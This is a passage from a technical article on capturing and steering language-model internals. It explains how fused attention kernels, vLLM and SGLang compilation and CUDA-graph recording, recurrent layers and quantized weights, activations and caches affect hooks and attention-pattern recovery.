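z_i' = \frac{z_i - P_{ij}\,v_j}{1 - P_{ij}} .
$$

Removing the first key from the worked example gives (16 − 2) ÷ (5/7) = 19.6, the same as a fresh softmax over the other two. The formula works well for a few small edits, but when $P_{ij}$ is close to 1, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by a tiny one, which causes large rounding errors in bfloat16.

Masks are simpler if the aim is only to block attention. Hugging Face models that use PyTorch's built-in attention function accept a matrix to add to the attention scores, where an entry of $-\infty$ blocks a connection. One mask usually applies to every head and takes 134 MB at 8,192 tokens. The FlashAttention-2 option doesn't accept these masks.

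FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch, lets the researcher put her own function inside the fused kernel. As PyTorch describes it, the function receives each score with its batch, head, query and key index, and returns the score that the softmax will use. This one cuts a single connection in head 3:

```python
def cut(score, b, h, i, j):
    hit = (h == 3) & (i == 500) & (j == 20)
    return torch.where(hit, -float("inf"), score)
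```

The function can also read values from a stored tensor, as in a Colfax Research example that adds a position-dependent bias to each score. Researchers can use this to patch in a whole attention pattern from another run, provided that run stored the pattern. If the function returns the logarithm of each stored weight, the softmax reproduces the pattern, because the weights already sum to 1.

FlexAttention is much better for intervention than for capture. The user-supplied function returns only a score. PyTorch offers just two extra outputs, the log-sum-exp $L_i$ and the maximum score $m_i$ of each row, and labels the feature a prototype. A researcher can at least use these to compute the largest attention weight in each row, $e^{m_i - L_i}$.

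### What the slower kernels cost

In Hugging Face Transformers, `set_attn_implementation("eager")` switches a loaded model to the basic implementation, so a researcher can run most prompts with the faster fused kernel and switch for the ones she wants to study. The basic code computes the softmax in 32-bit precision, which briefly takes another 8.6 GB of memory at 8,192 tokens. An 80 GB GPU can handle that for one layer at a time but can't hold the patterns of all 36 layers, so she should leave `output_attentions` off and use a hook on each attention module to save the rows or averages she needs before the program frees the rest.

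The speed penalty for using a programmable kernel has shrunk. According to a talk at the PyTorch Conference (2026), FlexAttention reached about 60% of FlashAttention-3's throughput on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the gap was much wider on Blackwell. PyTorch then connected FlexAttention to FlashAttention-4, and PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports speedups of 1.2 to 3.2 times over the older version when arithmetic is the bottleneck.

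Inside a serving engine, a researcher can instead modify the engine's own kernel. Very few people could safely change FlashAttention-3, which has around 70,000 lines of code, but vLLM also ships an attention kernel of roughly 800 lines written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs. In late 2025 IBM Research measured the Triton kernel at 100.7% of FlashAttention-3's performance for long decodes with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. A researcher who starts from the Triton kernel therefore gives up very little decode speed, although whatever she adds will slow it down somewhat.

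### Latent attention and keys that never exist

Qwen3-8B computes and stores a key for every token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 instead use *multi-head latent attention* (MLA), which caches one compressed vector $c_j$ per token and derives every head's keys and values from it. In DeepSeek-V3, $c_j$ has 512 numbers, and a head's key is $W c_j$, where $W$ is a 128 × 512 matrix. Each layer has 128 heads, so storing separate keys and values would take 32,768 numbers per token per layer.

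During decode, the engine avoids building the keys by moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product:

$$
q^\top (W c_j) = (W^\top q)^\top c_j .
$$

The left side builds a key for every earlier token. The right side multiplies the query by $W^\top$ once and compares the result with the cached vectors. With 8,192 earlier tokens, this cuts the work for one head from about 540 million multiplications to about 4 million. Engineers call this *absorbing* the weights into the query. The values work the same way. Since $\sum_j a_{ij}(W_V c_j) = W_V \sum_j a_{ij} c_j$, the kernel averages the compressed vectors, then multiplies once by $W_V$ to get the head's output.

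A single fixed $W$ cannot include the rotation, because the rotation depends on the token's position. The model therefore keeps a separate rotated key of 64 numbers that all heads share, and adds its dot product to the score.

The program therefore never computes a head's own keys and values during decode. A researcher can easily recover them by multiplying the cached $c_j$ by the head's matrices. Attention patterns don't require the keys, since $W^\top q$, $c_j$ and the shared rotated parts are enough to compute the scores. Intervening is harder because changing $c_j$ changes the keys and values of all 128 heads at once, so an edit to a single head has to act on its scores or its output.

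Prefill usually builds the keys and values explicitly because thousands of queries can then use them. In vLLM, the `kv_b_proj` module builds them. Decode uses rearranged copies of that module's weights and never calls the module itself. A hook on `kv_b_proj` therefore captures keys and values for the prompt but not for the answer, and it raises no error.

### What serving engines fuse in the rest of the layer

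Fusions outside attention also keep values from being stored in main memory, especially when the engine uses *quantization*, which stores numbers in fewer bits along with scale factors to convert them back. For one Qwen3 layer with 8-bit activations, PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* lists 16 vLLM kernels before compilation and 11 after. The compiler can't merge anything into the matrix multiplications or the attention kernel, because their internals are opaque to it. Their inputs and outputs still pass through main memory, and the values that fusion keeps out of memory are computed between these kernels.

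The list depends on details unrelated to the model. The same layer runs as 14 kernels with a different 8-bit scheme and a matrix library called DeepGEMM, because vLLM's fusions don't support DeepGEMM's scale format.

vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* documents which fusions the engine applies at its default settings. The main ones for an interpretability researcher are these:

| Fusion | Default | What disappears | How to get it back |
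|---|---|---|---|
| Residual addition, normalization, quantization | On, with conditions | The normalized vector in 16 bits | Normalize the residual stream again |
| Summing across GPUs, residual addition, normalization | On for small batches on Hopper and Blackwell, if several GPUs share each layer | The full output of the attention or MLP block | Add up the GPUs' partial outputs |
| SiLU, multiplication, quantization | On, with conditions | The MLP neurons in 16 bits | Recompute from the gate and up values |
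| Query and key normalization, rotation | Off | Normalized queries and keys before rotation | Normalize the projection's output |
| Rotation, cache write | AMD only, with conditions | Separate copies of the rotated keys | Read them from the cache |
| Attention, quantization | Off | Head outputs in 16 bits | Run attention again |

Turning off vLLM's quantization fusion with `fuse_norm_quant=False` usually doesn't recover the 16-bit value on Nvidia GPUs. There, vLLM normally leaves the fusion to PyTorch's compiler, which produces a faster fused kernel than vLLM's own, and the setting doesn't stop the compiler from fusing.

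Where vLLM does use its own kernel for the first fusion in the table, the residual stream is still available. The kernel replaces the three operations and returns the quantized vector, its scale and the updated residual. But it updates the residual in place, so a hook that saves a reference to that tensor instead of a copy can end up with 36 references to the same memory, which holds the stream as it was after the last layer. Calling `.clone()` in the hook prevents this.

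The multi-GPU fusion gives operators the largest speedup, 5% to 20%, compared with 1% to 4% for the two quantization fusions that are on by default. Whether vLLM uses it depends on the batch size. With two GPUs, vLLM uses the fused kernel for tensors up to 64 MB, which is about 8,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B, so the same block output can be stored in one step and not in the next. If the partial outputs are gone, a researcher can recover the block output, with some rounding error, by subtracting the residual stream before the addition from the stream after it.

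MLP neurons matter more to circuit analysis than normalized vectors do. Without quantization, vLLM's kernel for SiLU and multiplication writes the neurons to main memory and drops only $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)$. With quantization, main memory holds the neurons in 8 or 4 bits. The gate and up values are also in memory because a matrix multiplication outputs them directly, and recomputing each neuron from them takes one SiLU and one multiplication. The recomputed neurons are more precise than the ones the model used in its next step, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to reproduce the model's computation exactly.

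Fusing attention with quantization would cause the worst of these losses if it were on by default. The compiler pass in vLLM removes the separate quantization step and has the attention kernel write its output directly in 8 or 4 bits. The 16-bit output is never stored, so recovering it requires recomputing attention from the queries, keys and values. For MLA models, the fusion yields no savings yet because the kernels still write the full-precision output to a buffer first.

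Specialized kernels can fuse more steps than the defaults do. Tencent's attention backend combines query and key normalization, rotation, the cache write and, for 8-bit models, quantization of the queries in a single kernel. With 8-bit queries, the full-precision rotated queries no longer reach main memory, so a researcher who needs them to rebuild an attention pattern has to recompute them from the packed projection. So far this backend supports only Tencent's Hy3 models. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM also has a fusion stage, and the company's *Post-Load Fusion Stage* lists a fusion of attention with 8-bit quantization.

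### Fused experts

A simple mixture-of-experts layer copies each expert's tokens into a separate buffer, applies the expert's matrices, and adds the weighted results back in the original token order. Each stage writes its results to main memory. Tencent's expert backend for vLLM skips the first copy by using a routing index to look up each token during the gate and up multiplication. A fused kernel then applies the activation function and converts the result to 8 bits. The last stage sums the chosen experts' outputs for each token.

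The missing copy held no new information, since it only repeated the layer's input in another order. However, the full-precision values of each expert's neurons are not kept, and outside code receives the experts' outputs only as a weighted sum. As with stacked experts, a researcher can recompute one expert's contribution from the layer's input and the routing choices.

Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, also have a *shared* expert that processes every token. Tencent's backend can add the shared expert's output in the same final step. AMD's *vLLM V1 performance optimization* describes a similar option, off by default, that moves the shared expert's computation into the fused kernel. With either option, researchers who capture the layer's output can no longer see the routed experts' contribution separately from the shared expert's. They can still separate the two by running the shared expert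 alone and subtracting its output.

### Recurrent layers keep only some of their states

Several recent models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent ones, such as state-space or linear-attention layers. These store a fixed-size matrix for each head instead of a growing list of keys and values. In a simple version, token $t$ updates the state and reads from it like this:

$$
S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad z_t = S_t^\top q_t ,
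$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older content fade. The state is the layer's whole memory of the text so far, which makes it an obvious thing to probe.

Saving a recurrent layer's state after every token takes a lot of memory. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next, which the Qwen team released in 2025, are recurrent, and each has 32 heads with a 128 × 128 state per head. One layer's state takes about 1 MB in bfloat16. Saving it after every token of an 8,192-token prompt would take 8.6 GB per layer, twice as much as the attention patterns of a Qwen3-8B layer for the same prompt.

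Prefill kernels avoid this by working in chunks, commonly of 64 tokens. They compute the state at each chunk's border and get the outputs inside the chunk from a small matrix of query-key products, much like ordinary attention. They never compute the states between borders. With 64-token chunks, they compute 128 states instead of 8,192. Those 128 states take up 134 MB per layer, and outside code often receives only the last one.

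A researcher who wants the state at token 1,000 can start from the nearest earlier border and replay the update, at most 63 steps, if she has the keys, values and fading factors for those tokens. Working backwards from a later state is unreliable because each step divides by $\alpha_t$, which makes rounding errors grow quickly wherever the layer has faded the state. During decode, the engine overwrites the state at every new token, so she has to save either the states or the inputs as they are computed.

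Intervening is easier here than with a fused attention pattern, because these kernels generally accept a starting state and can return the final one. To change the state at token 1,000, a researcher runs the model up to that token, edits the returned state, and passes it in as the starting state for the rest of the prompt.

### One kernel for the whole model

For small models and small batches, launching a separate kernel for every operation leaves the GPU idle much of the time. To avoid this, some engineers put the whole forward pass into a single *megakernel*. Stanford's Hazy Research group released one for Llama 3.2 1B in May 2025. Each of the GPU's processors works through a list of instructions, and one instruction can cover, for example, a normalization, the gate and up projections, and the SiLU.

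As in any fused kernel, intermediate values within an instruction are never written to main memory. Most results passed between instructions are, since a different processor may need them next. Hooks still can't read them while the model is running, because no Python runs and no other kernel starts until the model has finished. By then, later layers have overwritten earlier layers' results in the buffers they share.

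If each layer had its own buffer, a program could capture the values by copying the buffers out after the kernel ends. Intervening on a value requires adding a step to the kernel's instruction list, between the instruction that writes the value and the one that reads it. Either change requires rebuilding the kernel. A researcher who can't do that has to rerun the same tokens through an ordinary implementation.

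## Compiled and recorded graphs: why hooks stop firing

Few models run as a megakernel. Most serving engines keep separate kernels but remove the Python code that launches them by compiling the model, recording its GPU work as a CUDA graph, or both. Removing that code also stops hooks from running. A *compiled graph* is a version of the model that a compiler has traced and rewritten.

### What torch.compile does with a model

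`torch.compile` is PyTorch's compiler. When the model first runs, a component called Dynamo steps through the Python code and notes every tensor operation. PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) describes what this tracing produces:

- **A graph.** This is a flat list of tensor operations. The module calls that triggered hooks are gone.
- **Residual bytecode.** This is replacement Python code for side effects that are not tensor operations, such as appending to a list.
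- **Guards.** These are checks on what Dynamo assumed while tracing, such as the shape and number format of the input. They run before every later call. If they fail, PyTorch traces the code again and compiles another version.

Some Python code, such as a call that saves a tensor to disk, can't go into a graph. When Dynamo reaches such code, it makes a *graph break*. It compiles the operations before the unsupported code, leaves that code to ordinary Python, and starts a new graph after it.

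A second component turns each graph into kernels and fuses neighbouring operations. In the MLP code shown earlier, it would merge the SiLU and the multiplication, so `act` would never reach main memory. A graph break between those two lines prevents the merge. According to PyTorch's compiler FAQ, most of the gains in computation come from such local fusions, so a break hurts performance less where there was nothing to fuse.

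### Hooks registered before and after compilation

`torch.compile` used to ignore module hooks. Dynamo now traces through `__call__`, the method that runs them, so whether a hook fires depends on when the researcher registers it.

According to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023; last updated January 2026), a hook should work if a researcher installs it before calling `torch.compile` and doesn't change it afterward. The hook's tensor operations become part of the graph. If the hook appends the module's output to a list, that tensor becomes an output of the graph, so the compiler has to write it to main memory. The residual bytecode then appends the tensor to the list on every call.

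By default, a hook that a researcher registers after compilation does nothing, because PyTorch keeps running the version it already compiled and no guard checks whether the hooks have changed. Removing a hook after compilation also has no effect, which is arguably worse. If she compiles a model with a steering hook, collects steered answers, then removes the hook and reruns the same prompts as a baseline, the baseline will be steered too, and no error will appear.

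Hook changes made after compilation can also take effect halfway through an experiment. A prompt of a new length may fail the shape guard, causing PyTorch to trace the code again with whatever hooks are registered at that moment.

Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` adds the missing guards, so PyTorch recompiles when a hook changes, but it also slows every call. The developers left these guards off because most users have no hooks. *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default*, PyTorch's note on that change, acknowledges the resulting "silent correctness issues". A researcher who changes hooks only occasionally can call `torch.compiler.reset()` after each change to discard the compiled versions.

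Backward hooks generally work as well, but a compiled piece of the model returns all its gradients at once, so the hooks inside it fire together at the end instead of one by one as the backward pass reaches each module.

### Recording and replaying GPU work

To make a CUDA graph, the program puts the GPU's work queue into capture mode and runs the model's Python code once. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* explains that capture mode records each kernel launched and its arguments, including the memory addresses it reads and writes, without running it. A single call then replays the whole sequence with the same arguments. For each new input, the program copies the data into the original input tensor, replays the graph, and reads the result from the original output tensor.

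Take a three-line hook on layer 20 of an uncompiled model:

```python
def hook(module, args, output):
    count[0] += 1            # Python only
    saved.append(output)     # Python only
    output += v              # launches a GPU kernel
```

The researcher registers the hook, does three warm-up runs, records a graph and replays it 1,000 times. Python executes all three lines during recording. The first two only change Python objects, so the graph doesn't include them. The third launches an addition, which the graph does include. Every replay therefore adds `v`, and the steering works. But after the 1,000 replays, `count` is still 4 and `saved` still has four entries, which makes the capture seem broken.

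The researcher can still use the last entry in `saved` to read layer 20's output after each replay, with `v` already added. The list held a reference to that tensor during recording, so PyTorch did not reuse its memory for later layers. Each replay overwrites the previous output, so the researcher has to clone the tensor before the next replay to keep its value. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, a troubleshooting guide, gives an example without cloning in which three saved results that should be 1, 2 and 5 all come out as 5.

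Recording also freezes parts of an intervention:

- **The vector's address.** `v.copy_(w)` changes the steering, because the graph reads `v` from the same place each time. `v = w` only changes what the Python name refers to.
- **Python numbers.** In `output += 0.5 * v`, the strength stays at 0.5 for every replay. Keeping it in a GPU tensor and updating that tensor with `fill_()` solves this.
- **Branches.** An `if` that decides whether to steer runs once, and every replay repeats that decision. The hook can compute both results and choose between them on the GPU with `torch.where`.

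A hook registered after recording never runs, unless it is on the outermost module. In an example from NVIDIA, a recorded model has hooks on four modules, and only the top-level one fires. Hooks that call `.cpu()` or `.item()` instead fail with an error message during recording, because these calls make the CPU wait for the GPU, as NVIDIA's *Capture Failures* explains.

PyTorch can also compile and record in one step, with `torch.compile(mode="reduce-overhead")`. It warms up on the first call, records on the second and replays the recording from the third onward. The residual bytecode stays outside the recording, so the `append` in a traced hook still runs on every call. PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* (2023) reports that reading an output after a later run has overwritten it raises an error, which makes this mode safer than recording by hand.

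### Why engines record, and which modes they offer

In decode, each request contributes one token per step, so most kernels finish very quickly, and Python may take longer to launch a kernel than the GPU takes to run it. The uncompiled 8-bit Qwen3 layer from the previous section has 16 kernels, so 36 layers have 576. If Python takes 10 microseconds to launch each one, the launches take almost 6 milliseconds per step. An H100 can read 8 GB of weights in about 2.5 milliseconds, so it would be idle for more than half the step. Replaying a recorded graph replaces the 576 launches with one.

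Recording can speed up prefill too. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang*, by developers of the SGLang serving engine, times the prefill of single requests with gpt-oss-120b on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Prefill was 1.93 times as fast with the whole forward pass recorded as in eager execution. The time hardly changed over a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, which suggests that launching kernels was the bottleneck.

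A CUDA graph fixes the size of every tensor, so engines record one graph for each of several batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. If 13 requests run in a graph recorded for 16, any tensor the researcher saves during that decode step has three rows of padding to discard.

Engines differ in how much of the forward pass they record:

| Mode | What goes into CUDA graphs | Where Python still runs |
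|---|---|---|
| Eager | Nothing | Everywhere, so all module hooks fire |
| Piecewise | The stretches between attention operations | At each attention operation |
| Full | The whole forward pass | Only before and after the forward pass |
| Breakable | Everything except marked functions | Inside the marked functions |

Piecewise graphs leave out attention because it may need information that changes between steps, as AMD's *ATOM compilation & CUDA graphs guide* explains for the company's own engine. In vLLM, leaving attention out does little to help an ordinary forward hook, because the compiler has already removed the module calls that would trigger it. Ko and colleagues' vLLM plug-in runs PyTorch hooks only in eager mode.

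A researcher who is willing to edit the engine can access much more. Python code inside the attention operation can read the queries, keys, values and head outputs. The residual stream entering the layer also passes from one recorded piece to the next at this point, so code between the pieces can copy it or add a steering vector to it. But the added vector takes effect only from this layer's MLP onward, because the previous piece has already computed the layer's queries, keys and values.

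**Full graphs** leave no gaps. By default, vLLM uses them for decode-only steps and piecewise graphs for steps that include prefill. Code placed in the attention operation therefore captures the prompt but misses most or all of the answer.

Which hooks fire can vary from step to step. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* says that the engine chooses a graph based on what is in the batch and may use none if none fits. If the attention kernel doesn't support the configured graph mode, the engine switches to the closest one it does support, so the same settings can let Python run at different steps on different hardware. Setting `enforce_eager=True` turns off both compilation and recording and is the simplest way to make ordinary hooks work.

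**Breakable graphs** appeared in SGLang in February 2026 and have since become its default for prefill. A developer marks a function with `@eager_on_graph`. When recording reaches that function, SGLang closes the current graph, runs the function in ordinary Python, and starts another graph. It keeps the tensor the function returned, because the next graph will read from its memory address. On every replay, the function runs again and SGLang copies the new result into that tensor.

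SGLang's developers mainly wanted to avoid compiling the model, and they use the breaks for operations such as attention that are hard to record. The same mechanism would suit a researcher very well:

```python
@eager_on_graph
def tap(x):
    saved.append(x.clone())
    return x + v
```

Both lines run on every replay, and `v` can be a different tensor each time. Ordinary forward hooks also fire on any module that a marked function calls.

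Each break adds another graph launch and some Python time. In the gpt-oss-120b test, prefill with breakable graphs was 1.70 times as fast as eager execution and took about 14% longer than with a full graph. This is roughly the overhead of a break in every layer. The relative overhead would probably be higher in decode, where the kernels are shorter.

SGLang also has an option, `--debug-cuda-graph`, that treats the entire forward pass as one break. The model then runs eagerly, but with the same padding, fixed buffers and preparation steps as a recorded run. LMSYS presents it as a way to check whether recording causes a bug. Researchers can use it to make every hook fire while keeping most of the serving code in place, but the model runs at eager speed.

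### Capturing values during replay

Since a replay repeats GPU work, a capture can survive in a full graph if it consists only of GPU work. The simplest way is to allocate a buffer before recording and have the hook copy into it:

```python
buf = torch.empty(256, 4096, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device="cuda")

def hook(module, args, output):          # output: (tokens, 4096)
    buf[:output.shape[0]].copy_(output)
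```

The copy becomes part of the graph, so `buf` contains the layer's latest output after each replay, and ordinary Python code can read it before the next replay. Ko and colleagues now use buffers like this by default.

Decoding up to 256 requests at a time requires only 75 MB of buffers, with one buffer for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Prefilling 8,192 tokens requires 2.4 GB, which would otherwise hold the KV cache for 16,384 tokens.

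If `torch.compile` does the recording, PyTorch allows writes to the buffer when it is registered on a module, but a function that writes into an ordinary input tensor runs without a CUDA graph. PyTorch logs a message when this happens, and the only other symptom is lower speed.

### DMI-Lib's ring buffer

Giving every hook point its own buffer wastes memory when many hook points are in use, and requires emptying all the buffers between steps. DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' capture library, sends every captured tensor through one shared buffer on the GPU. Each hook point calls a *custom operator*, a function written in CUDA that PyTorch treats as a single operation. The compiler doesn't trace into it, so the operator causes no graph break, and the kernel it launches can go into a CUDA graph. DMI-Lib adds the hook points to a vLLM model after the weights load and before the engine records anything.

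Each capture then goes through these steps:

1. The kernel copies the tensor into a *ring buffer*, a block of GPU memory that the program fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. The recorded arguments never change, so the current write position has to be a value in memory that each copy moves forward.
2. When the copy is complete, the kernel writes a 64-byte note with the tensor's location and length to a second ring, which the CPU can check cheaply.
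3. A separate CPU thread watches for these notes and moves the data off the GPU in batches while the model continues.
4. The CPU attaches the labels, such as the request and the token positions. The kernel doesn't record these. The CPU puts them in a queue before each step, in the order in which the hook points will run, and later matches the two by position.

The user has to choose the active hook points before the run, because that choice changes the graph. Which requests are captured can change from step to step without changing the graph. Before each step, the CPU writes to a fixed address a list of the rows to keep, and the copy kernel reads that list and copies only those rows.

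Steering can work the same way, although DMI-Lib itself only captures internals. If the recorded operation is `output += strength * v`, and `strength` is a GPU tensor with one entry per token, the engine can steer some requests in a batch and leave the others unchanged by setting their entries to zero.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the ring buffer contributes by removing it, which makes the hook points fall back to Python callbacks. They ran Qwen3-1.7B in Hugging Face Transformers on a workstation GPU, with 64 prompts of 128 tokens, and timed one prefill step and the last of ten decode steps.

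| | Prefill overhead | Decode overhead |
|---|---|---|
| With the ring buffer | 1.36% | 5.05% |
| Without it | 21.63% | 63.67% |

Data transfer adds about 3.4 percentage points of decode overhead with or without the ring. That is 67.1% of the total overhead with the ring, but only 5.3% of the much larger total without it. Nearly all of the difference in overhead comes from slower computation, because the callbacks disturb the optimized code and prevent CUDA graph replay. A model this small spends relatively little time on each kernel, so callbacks would probably slow a large model less.

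The ring can't help when the model produces values faster than the link to the CPU can carry them. With all 325 hook points active during prefill, attention patterns included, the overhead was between 575% and 726%, and a larger ring only postponed the slowdown. Skipping some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%.

### Jitted functions in JAX

JAX, Google's numerical computing library, has the same problem. It has no module hooks, and developers normally wrap the whole forward pass in `jax.jit`. On the first call, JAX runs the function's Python code with placeholders instead of numbers and compiles the operations it finds. Later calls with inputs of the same shape and type skip the Python code, so a `print` inside the function runs once and shows a placeholder. Appending an intermediate value to an outside list also stores a placeholder, and computing with it later raises an error.

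A model function can make an internal value readable by returning it along with its normal output. Flax, a neural network library for JAX, has a method called `sow` that collects values under chosen names and returns them together, so the author doesn't have to pass each one up through every layer. `jax.debug.callback` instead sends a value to a Python function while the compiled program runs. It is the closest thing in JAX to a capture hook, but nothing the Python function returns goes back into the model. To support an intervention, the model function needs an extra argument for the new value and a line of code that uses it. Mishax and Penzai, two JAX toolkits for interpretability research, make such changes easier in existing models.

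## Quantization: which numbers the model used

In a quantized model, a hook in the right place can return a tensor of the right shape whose values differ from the ones the model went on to use. Engineers may quantize weights, activations, the KV cache or all three, and the rounding causes a different problem for researchers in each case.

### Scale factors and block formats

The simplest method picks one *scale* $s$ for a group of numbers, divides each number by $s$, and stores the nearest integer. Multiplying by $s$ converts it back:

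$$
\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{q_{max}} .
$$

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses this rule, where $q_{max}$ is the largest integer available: 127 for signed 8-bit integers and 7 for signed 4-bit ones. Here are four numbers in 4 bits, with $s = 3.10/7 \approx 0.443$:

| Original | Divided by $s$ | Stored integer | Converted back |
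|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.50 | −1.13 | −1 | −0.443 |
| 3.10 | 7 | 7 | 3.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The two small entries round to zero because they are below half the scale (0.22 here). The scale is this large because of the 3.10. If the other three numbers had their own scale, $0.50/7$, they would round to 0.143, −0.50 and 0.071. Most 4-bit formats therefore give each small block of numbers its own scale.

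| Format | Levels | Numbers that share a scale | The example becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | Evenly spaced integers | Often one output channel of a weight matrix | 0.122, −0.488, 3.10, 0.049 |
| INT4 | Evenly spaced integers | Often 32 to 128 | 0, −0.443, 3.10, 0 |
| NF4 | 16 levels, closer together near zero | 64 | 0, −0.573, 3.10, 0 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | Floating-point numbers up to 448 | Often one token, or a block of 128 | 0.125, −0.498, 3.10, 0.042 |
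| MXFP4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives | 32 | 0, −0.50, 3.00, 0 |
| NVFP4 | Same as MXFP4 | 16 | 0, −0.517, 3.10, 0 |

FP8 keeps the small entries because each number has its own exponent, but any number can be off by about 6%. MXFP4 restricts its scales to powers of two, so even the largest entry changes. NVFP4 stores each block's scale in FP8 and adds a second scale for the whole tensor. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

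### Packed weights

Computers address memory in bytes, so software packs two 4-bit weights into each one. After bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library, converts Qwen3-8B's $W_O$ to NF4, `o_proj.weight` is a single column of 8.4 million bytes, with the scales stored separately. The earlier code for recovering one head's contribution fails on this tensor because it has no columns to divide among the heads. The researcher has to unpack it first:

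```python
from bitsandbytes.functional import dequantize_4bit
w = module.weight
W = dequantize_4bit(w.data, w.quant_state)     # 4096 × 4096 again
```

Other formats pack their weights in a different order, so it's safer to use each library's own unpacking function than to write one.

FP8 weights are easier to misread. Each takes up one byte, so the matrix keeps its normal shape and `weight.float()` returns plausible numbers, but without their scales applied. Qwen's own FP8 version of Qwen3-8B has one scale for every 128 × 128 block of weights, and comparing heads without these scales will give wrong results without raising an error.

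Packing does not affect hooks on activations when only the weights are quantized. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) describes the usual NF4 setup, in which the library stores weights in 4 bits and converts them to bfloat16 for each computation. The activations are ordinary 16-bit tensors, and hooks read the exact values the next operation uses.

### Activations that the kernel rounds after the hook

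Many serving setups quantize activations too, because GPUs multiply 8-bit matrices faster than 16-bit ones. PyTorch's list of the kernels in a Qwen3 layer has four FP8 quantization steps, one just before each of the four matrix multiplications: the packed query-key-value projection, the output projection, the packed gate and up projection, and the down projection. The residual stream stays in 16 bits.

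If a linear module does this rounding internally, a pre-hook on the module reads the 16-bit input. The multiplication uses the rounded one, which may exist only inside a kernel. A researcher can reproduce it by applying the same rounding herself:

```python
x = args[0].float()                              # what the hook sees
s = x.abs().amax(-1, keepdim=True) / 448         # one scale per token
x_used = (x / s).to(torch.float8_e4m3fn).float() * s
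```

To reproduce the numbers the model used, a researcher has to match its quantization scheme. With one scale per 128 numbers, each token's input to `down_proj` in Qwen3-8B has 96 scales instead of one. Some kernels also restrict the scales to powers of two.

The bitsandbytes 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), also rounds most of each linear layer's input to 8 bits during the multiplication. A researcher who loads a model with `load_in_8bit=True` just to save memory therefore has the same problem.

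Interventions go through the same rounding. With integer formats, editing one entry can also change other entries in the same group. If an edit doubles the largest entry, the group's scale doubles too, and the smallest entries may round to zero. Some models instead use a fixed scale that engineers chose in advance from sample data. In those models, a strong steering vector can push values past the top of the range, where the kernel clips them.

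### Rounded keys and values in the cache

Storing the KV cache in FP8 halves its size, to 74 KB per token in Qwen3-8B. The rounded keys and values stay in the cache, so the rounding error affects every later step that attends to them. If rounding changes a key by $\delta$, its attention score for a query $q$ changes by $q \cdot \delta/\sqrt{128}$. An increase of 0.1 in one score raises that token's weight, before normalization, by about 10%.

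An attention pattern that a researcher rebuilds from captured 16-bit keys therefore differs from the pattern the model used. To rebuild the model's pattern, she can read the keys from the cache and multiply them by their scales. The difference is probably small in most heads with FP8, but it can be large with 4 bits. *Lynx* (2026) reports that ordinary INT4 quantization of the cache "significantly distorts" attention outputs. A few outliers stretch the scale, so most of the remaining values, which lie close to zero, are rounded to only a few levels.

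The same token can have two sets of keys. With Hugging Face's quantized cache, prompt tokens attend to one another's unrounded keys during prefill, and the cache then rounds those keys for use in decode. It also leaves the entries for a limited number of the newest tokens unrounded. A researcher comparing how the prompt and the answer attend to the same word would be comparing attention computed from keys at two precisions.

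### Gradients

Rounding is a staircase function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Researchers can still compute gradients with respect to a layer's input in a model that quantizes only its weights, because the weights are constants in that calculation. For $y = Wx$, the gradient with respect to $x$ needs only $W^\top$, and bitsandbytes unpacks the matrix in the backward pass as it does in the forward pass. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) used such gradients on 4-bit and 8-bit models to run integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Gradients with respect to the weights require an unpacked copy, since PyTorch cannot differentiate with respect to packed bytes.

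Quantizing activations makes the true gradient useless, so software usually computes gradients as if the rounding step did nothing. This *straight-through* estimate describes a slightly smoother model than the one that produced the output. Serving kernels often have no backward pass. *SiLU+Mul+FP8 Block Quant Pattern Matching Pipeline*, a set of notes on one of vLLM's fused kernels, explains that vLLM registers the kernel as a replacement for forward passes only.

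### When there is no full-precision checkpoint

Researchers can download the original bfloat16 weights for Qwen3-8B and may also find several quantized versions. The checkpoints that PyTorch benchmarked include FP8 versions from Qwen and Red Hat that use different scaling schemes, so "Qwen3-8B in FP8" does not identify one set of numbers.

Some developers publish only a low-precision version:

- **DeepSeek-V3** (December 2024) came out in FP8, with a script that converts the weights to bfloat16. DeepSeek trained the model in FP8 and kept more precise master weights during training, but did not publish them.
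- **gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b** (August 2025) store their expert weights in MXFP4. OpenAI trained the models with this format in the last stage.
- **Kimi K2 Thinking** (November 2025) has INT4 expert weights, and its developer, Moonshot AI, also trained it to tolerate the rounding.

Converting these releases to bfloat16 makes the weights readable but does not restore lost precision. For gpt-oss the conversion is exact, since an MXFP4 level times a power of two fits in bfloat16. DeepSeek's FP8 weights have 32-bit scales, so the conversion rounds each weight again, by up to 0.4%. Converted weights also take more memory. gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80 GB GPU as published but takes about 234 GB after conversion.

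For these models, the rounded weights are the reference. When a laboratory or a third party quantizes a model that researchers have already studied, it matters whether findings from the full-precision version carry over.

### Which findings carry over

The language-model experiments below mostly test 4-bit and 8-bit weights, in models small enough for an academic budget. None of them tests FP8 activations, MXFP4, NVFP4 or a quantized cache.

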